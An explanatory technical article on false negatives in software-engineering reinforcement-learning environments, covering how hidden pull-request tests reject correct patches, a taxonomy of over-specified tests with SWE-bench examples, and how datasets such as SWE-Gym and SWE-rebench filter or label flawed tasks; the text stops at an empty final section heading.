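# False negatives in repository-level software-engineering reinforcement learning environments

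## How hidden tests decide the reward

A coding agent is a language model that can open and edit files and run commands inside a software project. Companies and research groups train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Group-relative methods compare each attempt's score with those of the model's other attempts at the same task. Many of these tasks come from the history of real code repositories, and the score comes from tests that the agent never sees. An environment consists of the task, the repository, the tests and the machine set-up that runs them.

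A false negative is a patch (a set of code changes) that solves the task but fails the hidden tests. It receives no reward, so the training algorithm treats it the same as a broken patch.

The task format comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that measures how well models fix real bugs. Builders of training sets then adopted the format. For example, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 Python tasks.

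### From pull request to task

On GitHub, the site that hosts most of these projects, an issue is a ticket in which someone reports a bug or asks for a feature. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes. The project's maintainers discuss it and, if they like it, merge it into the code. Jimenez and colleagues keep a pull request if the maintainers merged it, if it names an issue that it resolves ("fixes #24"), and if it changes at least one test file. A script then cuts it into four pieces:

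- The **repository snapshot** is the project as it stood just before the pull request.
- The **task statement** consists of the issue's title and description, plus any comments posted before the pull request's first commit. The script drops later comments because they might give away the solution.
- The **gold patch** is every change in the pull request outside the test files.
- The **test changes** supply the hidden tests.

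The agent receives the snapshot and the statement and returns a patch. To score it, the harness (the program that runs the tests) restores a clean snapshot, installs the project, adds the test changes, applies the agent's patch and runs the affected test files. It then checks the results against two lists of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the fix, so they represent the problem described in the issue. Pass-to-pass tests already passed on the original code and must still pass, so they check that the rest of the project still works. The reward is 1 if every test on both lists passes and 0 otherwise.

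A patch gets no partial credit, and a test that never ran counts as failed. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so one line in one test can decide the reward. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue asks for type hints in pylint's diagrams. The gold patch happens to add a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden test file imports by name at the top. A patch that adds the type hints without defining a function of that name causes an import error, and none of the tests in the file run.

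### The admission check

Before a task enters a collection, its builders check that the tests work. In SWE-bench the check runs as follows.

1. Restore the snapshot and install the project.
2. Add the test changes, run the test files and record the result of each test.
3. Apply the gold patch, run the same files again and record the results.
4. Compare the two records. Tests that went from fail to pass form the first list, and tests that passed both times form the second. Discard the task if the first list is empty or if any step crashed.

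Jimenez and colleagues started from 93,139 pull requests. Of these, 11,407 met the conditions for conversion into tasks and 2,294 survived the check.

Other builders vary the procedure. Pan and colleagues require the gold patch to pass more tests than the original code does. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) adds a third run, of the original code without the new tests, and discards a pull request if a test that passed before the gold patch fails after it. Jimenez and colleagues also look at why tests failed in the first run. They drop a task if the record contains one of Python's two usual errors for a missing name, since such an error suggests that the tests call a name the gold patch invented, which a solver could not guess. This filter directly targets false negatives, but it let the pylint task into the benchmark, even though that task's import must have failed on the original code too.

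Without such a filter, these tasks are accepted. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes one in which an import error crashed the test framework before it ran any tests. After the gold patch was applied, all 21 tests ran and passed. A check that reads only the framework's exit code records this as a proper change from fail to pass, even though no test had checked the original code's behaviour.

All these versions score just two patches. One is the gold patch. The other is the empty patch, which changes nothing.

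### Correct patches and accepted patches

Two sets make it easier to see how little that covers. Take one task and imagine every patch that anyone could write for it. Let C be the set of correct patches. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, call a patch correct if it resolves the problem as the statement describes it and breaks no existing behaviour, and that definition will do here. Let A be the set of patches that the hidden tests accept. Then:

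- false negatives are C minus A, the correct patches that the tests reject;
- false positives are A minus C, the wrong patches that the tests accept.

In a perfect environment, A and C are the same set. The admission check shows that the gold patch is in A and the empty patch is not. The gold patch is assumed to be in C as well, because the maintainers merged it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the check shows only that the reward is attainable.

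A task would pass the check with either of two extreme hidden tests. If the test compared the repository character by character with the result of the gold patch, A would contain only the gold patch, and every other correct fix would be a false negative. If the test passed whenever any file had changed, A would contain every patch except the empty one. Real test suites lie somewhere in between, and passing the check does not show where.

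*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less artificial example. Lu and colleagues had coding agents write test suites for known issues and ran each suite against dozens of patches per task. One issue concerned Caddy, a web server that refused to start when its configuration listed several default addresses. The agent's suite failed on the original code and passed with the gold patch, which is all an admission check requires. It then rejected about half of the correct patches, partly because it required an error message for an empty address list, which the issue never mentions. Lu and colleagues count a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's own tests, so any errors in those tests carry over to their labels. The example still shows a false negative if even one of the rejected patches was in fact correct.

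Under the all-or-nothing rule, A is the intersection of the sets of patches that the individual tests accept. A single over-specified test, one that demands something neither the task statement nor the repository determines, is therefore enough to exclude a correct patch, even if the other tests are fair. Adding a test can shrink A but never enlarge it, so a builder who adds tests to catch false positives may create false negatives. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this when they compared studies of strengthened tests.

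Running the tests shows whether a patch is accepted (in A), but no program can determine whether it is correct (in C). The task statement is written in ordinary prose, so someone has to judge the patch against it. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) therefore stress in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that failing the tests does not by itself show that a patch is wrong, since the tests may reject a correct patch.

### Why pull-request tests ask for too much

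The order in which the issue, fix and tests were written helps explain why hidden tests reject correct solutions. The issue's author was writing first, to maintainers who knew the project and could ask questions, so there was no need to settle every detail. A developer then wrote a fix, often while discussing it with reviewers, and someone chose names, messages and return values along the way. The same developer typically wrote the tests to confirm that the fix worked, and could easily check the chosen message word for word because they already knew it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the same explanation, that such tests validate one specific change and weren't meant as a standard for every possible solution.

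OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, that leaves out information its hidden test requires. A user had noticed that one of the library's text-processing classes accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing something. An agent could reasonably make the setting work or remove it. The developers decided to deprecate it, keeping it for now but warning users that it will disappear, and they settled on the wording of the warning in the pull request's discussion. The hidden test requires a warning with that wording, but the agent never sees the discussion.

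This test is sound within the project, where it catches accidental changes to a message whose wording the developers chose. Zhang and colleagues note that a test for the original wording is a fair regression test but a wrong reward label. As a reward label, the test decides whether an outsider's patch counts as a solution, which is a different job from catching accidental changes.

A test can fairly require behaviour that the task description doesn't mention if the repository makes it clear. If all the neighbouring functions raise the same type of error for bad input, for example, a careful developer would do the same. A test is over-specified when it requires a particular choice that neither the task description nor the repository settles.

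### The share of tasks and the share of patches

There are at least two measures of how common false negatives are, and people often quote one as if it were the other. One is the share of tasks with an over-specified test, meaning a test that would reject some reasonable correct patch, whether or not any model ever writes that patch. The other is the share of correct patches that the tests reject, which depends on the patches a particular model writes.

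An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A training set has 100 tasks, and 30 of them have an over-specified test. In 20 of those, the test requires a detail that most developers would choose anyway, and in the other 10 it requires an arbitrary function name. A model makes ten attempts at each task. The last column gives the pass rate, the share of attempts that pass the hidden tests, assuming no wrong patch passes.

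| Tasks | Attempts | Correct patches | Correct patches rejected | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 with fair tests | 700 | 420 | 0 | 60% |
| 20 that demand a likely choice | 200 | 120 | 20 | 50% |
| 10 that demand an arbitrary name | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| All 100 | 1,000 | 580 | 60 | 52% |

Although 30% of the tasks are affected, the tests reject 60 of 580 correct patches, or about 10%. Suppose a second model attempts the same tasks. It is no better at fixing bugs, but it was trained on later versions of these projects. It makes the likely choice every time and recalls the arbitrary name in 30 of the 40 cases. The tests reject 10 of its 580 correct patches, less than 2%, even though the tests are unchanged and 30% of the tasks are still affected.

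Let c be the share of a model's attempts at a task that are correct, and r the share of those correct attempts that the tests reject. If every task has the same number of attempts, the overall share of correct patches rejected is the sum of c × r over all tasks, divided by the sum of c. A task the model rarely solves adds little to either sum, even if its tests reject every correct attempt. The pass rate on a task is c × (1 − r) plus the share of attempts that are false positives. A pass rate of zero could therefore mean either that c is zero because the task is hard or that r is one because the tests reject everything, and the pass rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

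The second model is plausible. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task statement does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter and roughly which Django release introduced it.

The share of tasks with over-specified tests can be larger than the share of correct patches rejected. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models judge the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench screened by human engineers, and both models flagged 117 tasks (23%) as over-specified. Thirty leading agents still solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, against 88% of the rest. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests and re-ran the agents' failed patches, each agent gained between 33 and 60 tasks, with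 a median of 45. The averages imply that a typical agent had originally solved about 373 tasks. If those patches and the 45 regained ones were all correct, the original tests had rejected 45 of 418 correct patches, or about 11%. This estimate is rough because some accepted patches are wrong and a loosened test can let a wrong patch through.

Aggarwal and Hu also report that 61% of the failed patches they re-ran on flagged tasks passed the loosened tests. This third quantity is a share of failures on suspect tasks, and it will nearly always look more alarming than a share of all correct patches.

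Tests that reject correct fixes can affect an even larger share of tasks in training data. Zhang and colleagues found at least one such test in 55% of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks they judged. Their small base model still passed some of these tasks in all eight attempts, so it lost no reward on them in that sample.

Lu and colleagues measured both quantities on the same agent-written test suites. The suites from Claude Opus 5 accepted 66.8% of correct patches on average, but they accepted every correct patch on only 31.3% of tasks. The second figure depends on how many correct patches are tried per task. Lu and colleagues tried about 45, and with only two or three they would have missed many of the suites that reject a correct patch.

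## Recognising tests that demand unstated details

One task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has a hidden test that is easy to recognise as fair. The issue describes a crash when calling `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")`. The fail-to-pass test makes the same call and checks that the result equals `2*x/(x-1)`. A reviewer for OpenAI's 2024 screening gave this test the best possible mark because any working fix will pass it.

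Over-specified tests commonly require a new name, an exact message, an arbitrary return value, a private helper, or behaviour beyond what the issue describes. One test can require several of these.

### New names

The type-hint task from pylint, pylint-4551, concerns pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws class diagrams. A user shows a class whose constructor takes `a: str = None` and would like to see `a : String` in the diagram. OpenAI quotes the import that makes many valid patches fail:

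`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

A patch could read the type hint inside the existing diagram code and print it next to the attribute. That would give the user what they asked for, but the tests would still crash at the import.

The import comes from a refactoring described in the commit message in GitHub's *Use Python type hints for UML generation*. The developer moved the logic for reading annotations into `utils.py` as reusable functions, then added unit tests for them. That is good practice inside the project, but an outsider has no reason to divide the code the same way. The message also mentions marking an attribute as optional when its default value suggests it, which the user's `a : String` doesn't do. So a patch that happened to use the right function name might still have returned the wrong text.

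A new name can also be a class, a module or a parameter, like Django's `edit_only`. These tests usually fail on the original code with an error about a missing name, which makes them the quickest kind to spot. But the error doesn't prove that a test is unfair, because tests for a function that the issue asks for by name fail in the same way.

### Exact messages

In scikit-learn-14520, the task about the ignored `copy` setting, the test calls `transform` with `copy=True` inside `pytest.warns(DeprecationWarning, match=msg)`, where `msg` begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22." To pass, the code must raise a `DeprecationWarning` and its message must match `msg`.

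The test requires a deprecation warning, which a developer who makes the setting work has no reason to add. It also requires specific wording, so a patch that deprecates the setting with the message "copy has no effect and will be removed" would fail. Relaxing the wording requirement would let the second patch pass but not the first, so it helps to list a test's requirements one by one.

*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) describes a case in which the rejected message may even be better than the one the test requires. In astropy-13033, a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the issue is a request for an exception that tells the user which required columns are missing. The test requires one particular sentence that lists the columns expected and the columns found. An exception reading "required column 'a' is missing" therefore fails, although it fully meets the request.

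Wang and colleagues call this pattern an unspecified literal (a literal is a value written out in the code, such as a string or a number). They look for three conditions:

- the test checks for a hard-coded literal;
- the gold patch introduces that literal as a fixed constant;
- the issue doesn't contain it word for word.

The second condition exempts results that any correct program would compute. The expected `2*x/(x-1)` in the `kernS` test is also a literal, but a fix has to compute it rather than just contain it. A script could check much of this by searching the text, although it would miss messages that the code assembles from parts. Astropy's message is probably one of these, since it includes the table's column names.

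### Arbitrary return values

Django has a form element that lets visitors pick a date from three menus. Slak reported in *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError* that anyone could crash a page containing this element by submitting the year 1234567821345678. The code passes the number to Python's date constructor, which can't handle integers that large. Slak gave the error, the line at fault and a page that reproduces the crash, but didn't say what the code should return instead.

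The hidden test for this task, django-16667, requires the string "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu point out that a correct fix could instead return the submitted values, as the same code already does for other invalid dates, and this fix would fail the test. A developer who follows the surrounding code would therefore lose the reward.

The arbitrary choice can also be a type, an order or the shape of an array. In django-11790, the issue is that the username field no longer includes the HTML attribute `maxlength`. The test requires the integer 255 in the field's stored settings. A patch that stores the string '255', as Django's own `CharField` does, produces the same HTML as the gold patch but fails. A test of the HTML would have accepted both patches.

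### Private helpers

Python developers start a name with an underscore to mark it as private, meaning that code elsewhere shouldn't rely on it. Tests written alongside a fix often rely on private names anyway. In dvc-3490, a task from the data-versioning tool DVC, Zhang and colleagues found a test that relies on a private method and a private flag, neither of which appears in the issue. A patch that corrects the reported behaviour without that method and flag gets no reward.

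A helper function can cause the same problem even if its name doesn't start with an underscore. The issue behind dvc-4005 is about DVC's metrics and plots, but the test directly calls a lower-level function, `DvcTree.open`. If a developer corrects the code for metrics and plots and leaves `DvcTree.open` unchanged, the user's problem is fixed, but the test still fails because it never runs the corrected code.

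Tests that use mocks can also depend on unstated details. A mock replaces a real function during a test and records how other code calls it. If the test checks that the patch called a particular internal function with particular arguments, a patch that produces the same result another way will fail.

Tests that call private helpers are harder to spot than tests that call new names. The helper may already exist in the original code, so the test can fail there with an ordinary wrong result instead of a missing-name error. A reviewer can find these tests by comparing the function the test calls with the one the user was calling when the problem appeared.

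### Behaviour beyond the issue

SymPy's `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue in sympy-18199 reports that the function leaves out the solution x = 0 when p divides a, for example in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. A short patch that adds 0 in this case resolves the issue.

The pull request, however, resolved three issues. According to its description, the function now supports composite moduli (values of p that aren't prime), and its tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often implemented the fix described in the task correctly, then failed the tests for the other two issues.

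Wang and colleagues found the same problem in sphinx-10614, where the pull request closes three issues but the task statement includes only one of them. They counted 12 such tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. This form of the problem is easy to check for, because the pull request's description normally lists every issue it closes.

Other tasks have only one issue, but the developer fixed the problem at a deeper level than the user reported it. In the issue behind django-13794, a user reports that the template filter `add` fails to join a string to a "lazy" string, whose text Django works out only when needed. One of the tests requires `+` to work on two lazy integers, outside the filter. A patch that changes only the filter fixes what the user reported but fails this test.

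The missing requirement may also appear later in the discussion, but the agent gets only the original description. In sympy-20916, a maintainer asked the reporter for more detail, and the reporter replied with code containing key information.

### How the kinds map onto other labels

In February 2026, OpenAI divided these problems into two groups. "Narrow" tests, such as those for pylint-4551, enforce specific implementation details and so reject working patches, while "wide" tests, such as those for sympy-18199, check functionality that the description doesn't mention. In July, OpenAI renamed the groups "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The table assigns the other kinds of problem to these groups based on their definitions.

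| What the test demands | Case | February 2026 | July 2026 | Closest pattern in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new name | pylint-4551 | Narrow | Overly strict test | None |
| An exact message | scikit-learn-14520 | Narrow | Overly strict test | Unspecified literal |
| An arbitrary return value | django-16667 | Narrow | Overly strict test | Unspecified literal |
| A private helper | dvc-3490 | Narrow | Overly strict test | None |
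| Behaviour beyond the issue | sympy-18199 | Wide | Underspecified prompt | Scope creep or incomplete specification |

The newer names place the fault in the test in one case and in the statement in the other, which can mislead because every one of these errors is a mismatch between the two. OpenAI's July definition of an underspecified prompt covers any requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. The string "0-0-0" fits both that definition and "overly strict", so two careful auditors could put the same task in different groups. Their counts per group are comparable only if they worked from the same instructions.

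Some tests contradict the problem statement. According to the issue behind pylint-4661, pylint should follow a standard that puts a program's data under `~/.local/share`, but the test requires the user's cache directory. A patch that uses the location named in the issue therefore fails. OpenAI's July list labels such cases separately, as "misleading prompt".

### How often each cause appears

Zhang and colleagues recorded the causes for the 1,091 SWE-Gym tasks in which they found a false negative. About half of the tasks involve behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. About a fifth involve each of these: unspecified interfaces (new names and private helpers), exact strings and arbitrary design choices. A task can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

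A builder who searches only for tests that check exact messages, which are the easiest to find with a script, would therefore find about a fifth of the affected tasks. To find the largest group, someone has to compare what the tests check with what the issue means.

Wang and colleagues' hand labels provide a partial check on these shares. Two people labelled all 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks without running any alternative patches. They marked 17.6% as scope creep and 14.0% as incomplete specification, so between 18% and 32% of tasks have at least one of the two, depending on the overlap. Half of Zhang and colleagues' 1,091 tasks is about 27% of the 2,001 they judged, which is within that range. For exact values, Wang and colleagues' share is 15.9% and Zhang and colleagues' is roughly 11%. Part of that gap may arise because Wang and colleagues' category includes numbers as well as strings.

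The two audits agree less well on individual tasks. Zhang and colleagues found a false negative in 82% of the tasks the human annotators marked with one of these three patterns, but also in 37% of the other tasks. New names and private helpers, which have no pattern of their own in the human labels, probably explain some of the disagreement.

The mix also depends on earlier screening. Wang and colleagues found unspecified literals in only one of the 500 human-screened tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but still found scope creep in 4.4%. Yet OpenAI found narrow tests almost twice as often as wide ones. Its narrow category includes names and helpers, and it audited only the Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed. For an unscreened training set, the SWE-Gym shares are the better guide.

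### What a competent developer could infer

Whatever kind of detail a test demands, the demand is fair only if a competent developer could infer the detail from the task statement or the repository.

Aggarwal and Hu, who ask language models to rate tasks on a four-point scale, put the question in a usable form. If several competent developers who work in the repository each wrote a correct fix after reading the statement, but without seeing the tests or the gold patch, would all of their fixes pass?

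A test is still over-specified if most developers would choose the value it requires but a few would sensibly choose another.

Aggarwal and Hu count only reasonable fixes, which excludes contrived patches, patches that ignore part of the statement, and patches that handle only the literal example. For example, if a patch makes `kernS` work for the one string in the issue but leaves it crashing on similar strings, a test that tries a second string is fair.

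It can be hard to tell which details of the required behaviour are settled. Aggarwal and Hu give an invented example of a fair test. The issue reports that `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 instead of 3.0, and the test also checks that `round_half(-2.5)` returns -3.0, which they regard as the only sensible reading. But rounding every half upwards is also a common convention, and it would give 3.0 for the first call and -2.0 for the second. The test's fairness therefore depends on whether something else in the repository, such as the function's documentation, specifies how to round negative halves.

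The reader has to look at the repository, because nearby code and conventions often resolve what looks ambiguous in the issue. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the code for this reason. The repository can also provide evidence against a test. In the "0-0-0" case, the existing code suggests a different return value.

Wang and colleagues use a more objective criterion, calling an issue incomplete only if a maintainer asked the reporter for missing information. They reason that a model can't be expected to understand what a maintainer couldn't. However, this criterion misses choices that a developer made without asking anyone. On Slak's ticket, the maintainer replied "Thanks for this report" and asked nothing, but the return value was still impossible to infer.

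Some cases remain unclear even after a careful reading. The two families of language models in Zhang and colleagues' audit still disagreed on 128 of the 1,091 tasks.

### When upstream wording is a fair requirement

Someone might object that a test checking a message word for word belongs in the reward because it belongs in the project's test suite. Such checks are normal practice. Users search for error messages, other programs sometimes depend on them, and a maintainer can reasonably insist on a particular phrase.

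The objection holds for the project, but the agent works on the code from before the developers chose their wording. A fail-to-pass test fails on that code by definition, so it can't be checking that an existing message is unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues call such a test a wrong reward label for the task as stated. If the task statement gave the warning's text, the same test would be a fair label, because any developer could then comply.

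The objection holds for wording that existed before the fix. If a patch changes an old error message for no reason and a pass-to-pass test catches the change, the patch has broken something. The objection also holds if the project has a fixed template for its messages and the new message follows it. But pass-to-pass tests aren't always fair. In three tasks, Zhang and colleagues found pass-to-pass tests that still required old behaviour that had to change to resolve the issue.

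### Reading one test file

The following steps adapt the instructions Aggarwal and Hu give their language-model judges. Unlike those judges, the reader also has the repository and the pull request.

1. Read the task statement before the tests or the gold patch. Write down what it asks for, and whether it names a function or only describes a symptom.
2. Find the fail-to-pass tests and the lines that the pull request added to them. Include the imports at the top of the file.
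3. List each thing the tests require: names they import or call, inputs they try, mocks they check, and every value, type, order and message they compare.
4. Look for each item in the statement, then in the repository as it was before the fix. Cross out whatever either of them settles. Be suspicious of names and constants that appear only in the gold patch.
5. Compare the function that the tests call with the one that the user was calling, and check whether the pull request closes any other issues.
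6. For each item left, describe a reasonable fix that would fail because of it. If you can't think of one, cross the item out.
7. Record the exact line of the test together with the fix it would reject, so that someone can write that fix and run it.

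## Selecting tasks from pull requests

A collection of tens of thousands of tasks is too large for anyone to read every test file this closely, so builders put pull requests through a series of filters. They first apply rules about repositories and pull requests, then run the admission check. In newer collections, a language model also reads the issue and the tests. Most of these filters have other purposes, such as making sure the code installs, and only a few can find a false negative.

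### Choosing repositories and pull requests

For SWE-Gym, Pan and colleagues found 358 Python repositories created before July 2022 with more than 500 stars, 500 pull requests and 100 contributors. They used SWE-bench's extraction script to turn the pull requests into 64,689 candidate tasks. These criteria favour large, active projects but don't filter tasks by what their tests require.

The final SWE-Gym tasks also have larger gold patches than SWE-bench tasks, averaging about 70 edited lines in 2.5 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files. A larger fix usually involves more decisions, so the tests are more likely to depend on a decision that the issue doesn't specify.

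*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) began with about 450,000 Python pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories. It kept only those that maintainers had merged, that changed tests as well as other code, that touched at most 15 files, and that were linked to at most one issue.

That last rule removes one source of false negatives with little effort. It would have excluded sympy-18199 and sphinx-10614, where the pull request closed three issues and the agent saw only one. It doesn't catch cases where a developer goes beyond a single issue, as in django-13794, and it also discards some pull requests whose tests are fair. About 153,400 candidates remained after all the rules.

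The versions of the code that a builder compares to extract a task also matter. SWE-bench compares the code where the developer's branch began with the code after the merge. If other people's work reached the main branch in the meantime, their changes can end up in the gold patch and their tests among the hidden tests. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore compare the start of the branch with its last commit, which isolates the developer's own changes. If that commit is no longer available, they use the merged version and record this.

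*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection to 20 programming languages. It started with 29.5 million pull requests, of which 8.6 million changed tests and 806,000 also had a linked issue. Requiring both removed 97% of the pull requests, far more than any later filter for unfair tests did.

To get around the shortage of linked issues, they also released more than 120,000 tasks in which a language model writes the task statement from the pull request's description and the gold patch. They instructed the model not to mention code or the names of files, functions, classes and other symbols, because these might give away the solution. A statement written this way could supply other details that an issue leaves out, but it can't name a new function that a test imports, so that test is as unfair as it would be with an issue.

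### Building and running the environment

Pan and colleagues picked 11 of their 358 repositories and set up the environments partly by hand, which took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time. The admission check, which required the gold patch to pass more tests than the original code, left 2,438 tasks, nearly a third of them from pandas.

Their paper describes the tests as "expert-validated", but no step in building the full set runs a different correct patch or checks whether the tests require anything the issue doesn't mention. The two test runs are the only evidence that the tests are valid, so every kind of over-specified test can get through. This makes it less surprising that Zhang and colleagues' later audit found false negatives in more than half of the tasks.

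The closest thing to such a check is the filtering for SWE-Gym Lite, a subset of 230 easier tasks meant for quick experiments. It follows the rules of a similar SWE-bench subset, excluding tasks whose tests focus on error messages, whose issues are poorly described, or whose fixes edit more than one file. The first rule addresses one kind of over-specified test, but together the rules discard about 90% of the tasks, which is too many for most training sets.

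SWE-rebench replaces the manual set-up with a language model that reads a project's installation files and writes the set-up commands. The commands worked for at least one task in 31% of repositories. The admission check is stricter than SWE-Gym's. In the changed test files, the gold patch must make every test that failed on the original code pass, without breaking any that already passed. This process produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

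Like SWE-bench's builders, Badertdinov and colleagues search the output of the run on the original code for Python's missing-name errors. They point out that SWE-bench ran some projects' tests with error details switched off, which can hide these errors from a script that searches the output. This could explain how pylint-4551 got past SWE-bench's filter, although they don't discuss that task.

SWE-rebench keeps error details turned on and records the result with each training task. It keeps training tasks without a clean run because some of them are fair, for example when the issue itself reports an import error. It requires a clean run for the 294 tasks it uses as a benchmark, where losing some good tasks is acceptable.

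SWE-rebench V2 changes the test runs in two ways that affect false negatives:

- It runs the project's whole test suite instead of selected files. This catches more patches that break something, but each extra test is also another chance to reject a correct patch.
- It runs the validation three times and drops a task if any test's result changes. A test that fails at random will sometimes reject a correct patch even if it demands nothing unusual. This filter removed 970 tasks, or 3% of those that reached it.

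### A classifier trained on human labels

The admission check can't assess what a test requires, so SWE-rebench adds a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model. Given a task's issue, gold patch and test changes, the model predicts whether the tests verify the intended fix without relying too heavily on implementation details. Badertdinov and colleagues call this label test patch correctness and wanted it particularly for reinforcement learning.

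The training labels came from the human screening used to build SWE-bench Verified, in which three annotators scored each of 1,699 tasks. Separate labels cover how clear the issue is and how difficult the task is.

On 413 held-out validation tasks, the fine-tuned model correctly classified the tests as sound or flawed 67% of the time, up from 60% before fine-tuning. It found 42% of the flawed tests, up from 12%. Always answering "sound" would have been right 56% of the time, since 233 of the 413 tasks had sound tests. The model's results depend on interpreting a high score as a flawed test, as on the human annotators' scale.

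Those figures make it possible to work out what a builder would gain by dropping every task the classifier flags:

| | Flawed tests | Sound tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 180 | 233 | 413 |
| Dropped | about 76 | about 35 | about 111 |
| Kept | about 104 | about 198 | about 302 |

The builder would give up about 27% of the tasks to reduce the share with flawed tests from 44% to 34%. That may be worthwhile if tasks are plentiful, but many of the remaining tasks would still have flawed tests. The classifier may also be less accurate on new projects, because its training labels all came from SWE-bench's 12 repositories and it was then used on tasks from thousands of others. Its input also leaves out the rest of the repository, so it can't check whether a name or value missing from the issue can be inferred from nearby code.

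SWE-rebench keeps the flagged tasks and includes the labels in the dataset, so each user decides what to filter. In one published example, the issue begins "The new syntax doesn't work" and describes a problem with the "life" of cache tables. The test checks that the cache table's `life` equals 1. The model gave the issue a 3 for clarity, the worst score, but gave the test a 1, which is acceptable. The task would therefore pass a filter based on the test label but not one based on clarity.

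### Judges that rate the issue

SWE-rebench V2 replaces the classifier with two separate steps, and only one of them removes tasks.

Three language models (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2) rate each task's issue from 0 (well specified) to 3 (almost impossible to understand). According to the pipeline's description, a task stays only if all three consider the issue adequate. This cut the collection by 20%, from 41,349 tasks to 33,049.

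The judges also read the gold patch and the test changes, but they answer a question about the issue. So an issue can pass easily even if its tests check for something else. The pylint-4551 issue is a likely example, since it is clear and the problem is the function name in the test.

Badertdinov and colleagues tested different prompts against the same human annotations, counting an issue as underspecified if any of its three annotators had scored it 2 or 3. With the prompt they chose for the pipeline, a single judge was right 83% of the time when it called an issue underspecified, but it found only 10% of such issues. With a similar prompt that left out the gold patch and tests, it was right 75% of the time and found 24%. A model that has seen the fix may find the issue clearer than it is, which is a reason to have it judge clarity first.

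A third prompt, which GPT-5.2 had expanded with extra advice, found 40% of the underspecified issues and was right 66% of the time. They preferred the more cautious prompt because it wrongly flags fewer issues. A builder with more tasks than computing time might reasonably choose a less cautious one.

These numbers don't directly measure the three-judge filter. If one objection is enough to remove a task, three judges will find at least as many bad issues as any one of them. The paper also tests a "consensus" of the three, which found only 6%, but that figure fits a rule where all three must object. The 20% loss in the real pipeline seems to fit the one-objection rule better.

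### Warning labels

V2's other step does examine the tests. A single model, gpt-oss-120b, reads the issue, the test changes and the gold patch, then either calls the task cleanly solvable or gives it one of seven warning labels. The right-hand column of the table below relates each label to the kinds of false negative described earlier.

| Warning label | What the model looks for | What it could reveal |
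|---|---|---|
| B1, test suite coupling | Tests that span unrelated modules | Failures far from the fix, some of them real regressions |
| B2, implicit naming | String assertions for names that the issue doesn't give | New names |
| B3, external dependency | Links to documents that the issue doesn't quote | Requirements stated only behind the link |
| B4, ambiguous specification | Vague or missing criteria for success | Choices that the developer made alone |
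| B5, patch artifacts | Unrelated changes in the gold patch that the tests require | Behaviour beyond the issue |
| B6, implicit knowledge | Tests that insist on an approach the issue doesn't mention | Private helpers and implementation choices |
| B7, inline test | Tests inside the gold patch's ordinary code files | Tests that arrive only with the gold patch |

The labels came out of a study in which seven models each made three attempts at 300 tasks in five languages. Badertdinov and colleagues read the attempts and found that tests often required details missing from the task statement.

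V2 labels these tasks but does not remove them, so no tasks are lost unless a user filters by label. Anyone who trains on the full dataset therefore includes tasks that carry a warning about their tests. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the seven signals to the ensemble of judges, which could give the impression that V2 has already removed the flagged tasks.

To check the labels, Badertdinov and colleagues compared clean and flagged tasks with a similar mix of languages and patch sizes. GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the clean tasks and 6% of the flagged ones in at least one of three attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 28% and 8%. The labels clearly predict failure, but vague or unusually hard tasks would also have low pass rates, so this comparison can't show how many of the failed patches were correct. The paper doesn't report comparing the seven labels with human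 judgments.

The model reads only the changes and the issue, not the rest of the repository, so it may flag a name that follows an obvious convention in neighbouring files. It may also miss a test that calls an existing internal function instead of the one the user was calling. Liu and colleagues later wrote and ran alternative fixes for tasks from several datasets, and judged the tests of 1,227 tasks from SWE-rebench V2 over-restrictive.

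V2 also supplies a partial remedy. For each task, a model lists the new or changed functions and classes that the tests call, with their inputs and outputs, and a user can add this list to the task statement. The list would give an agent the name `get_annotation`, but not the warning text in scikit-learn-14520 or Django's "0-0-0", because the model lists only interfaces and is instructed to ignore constants.

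### An agent that explores the repository

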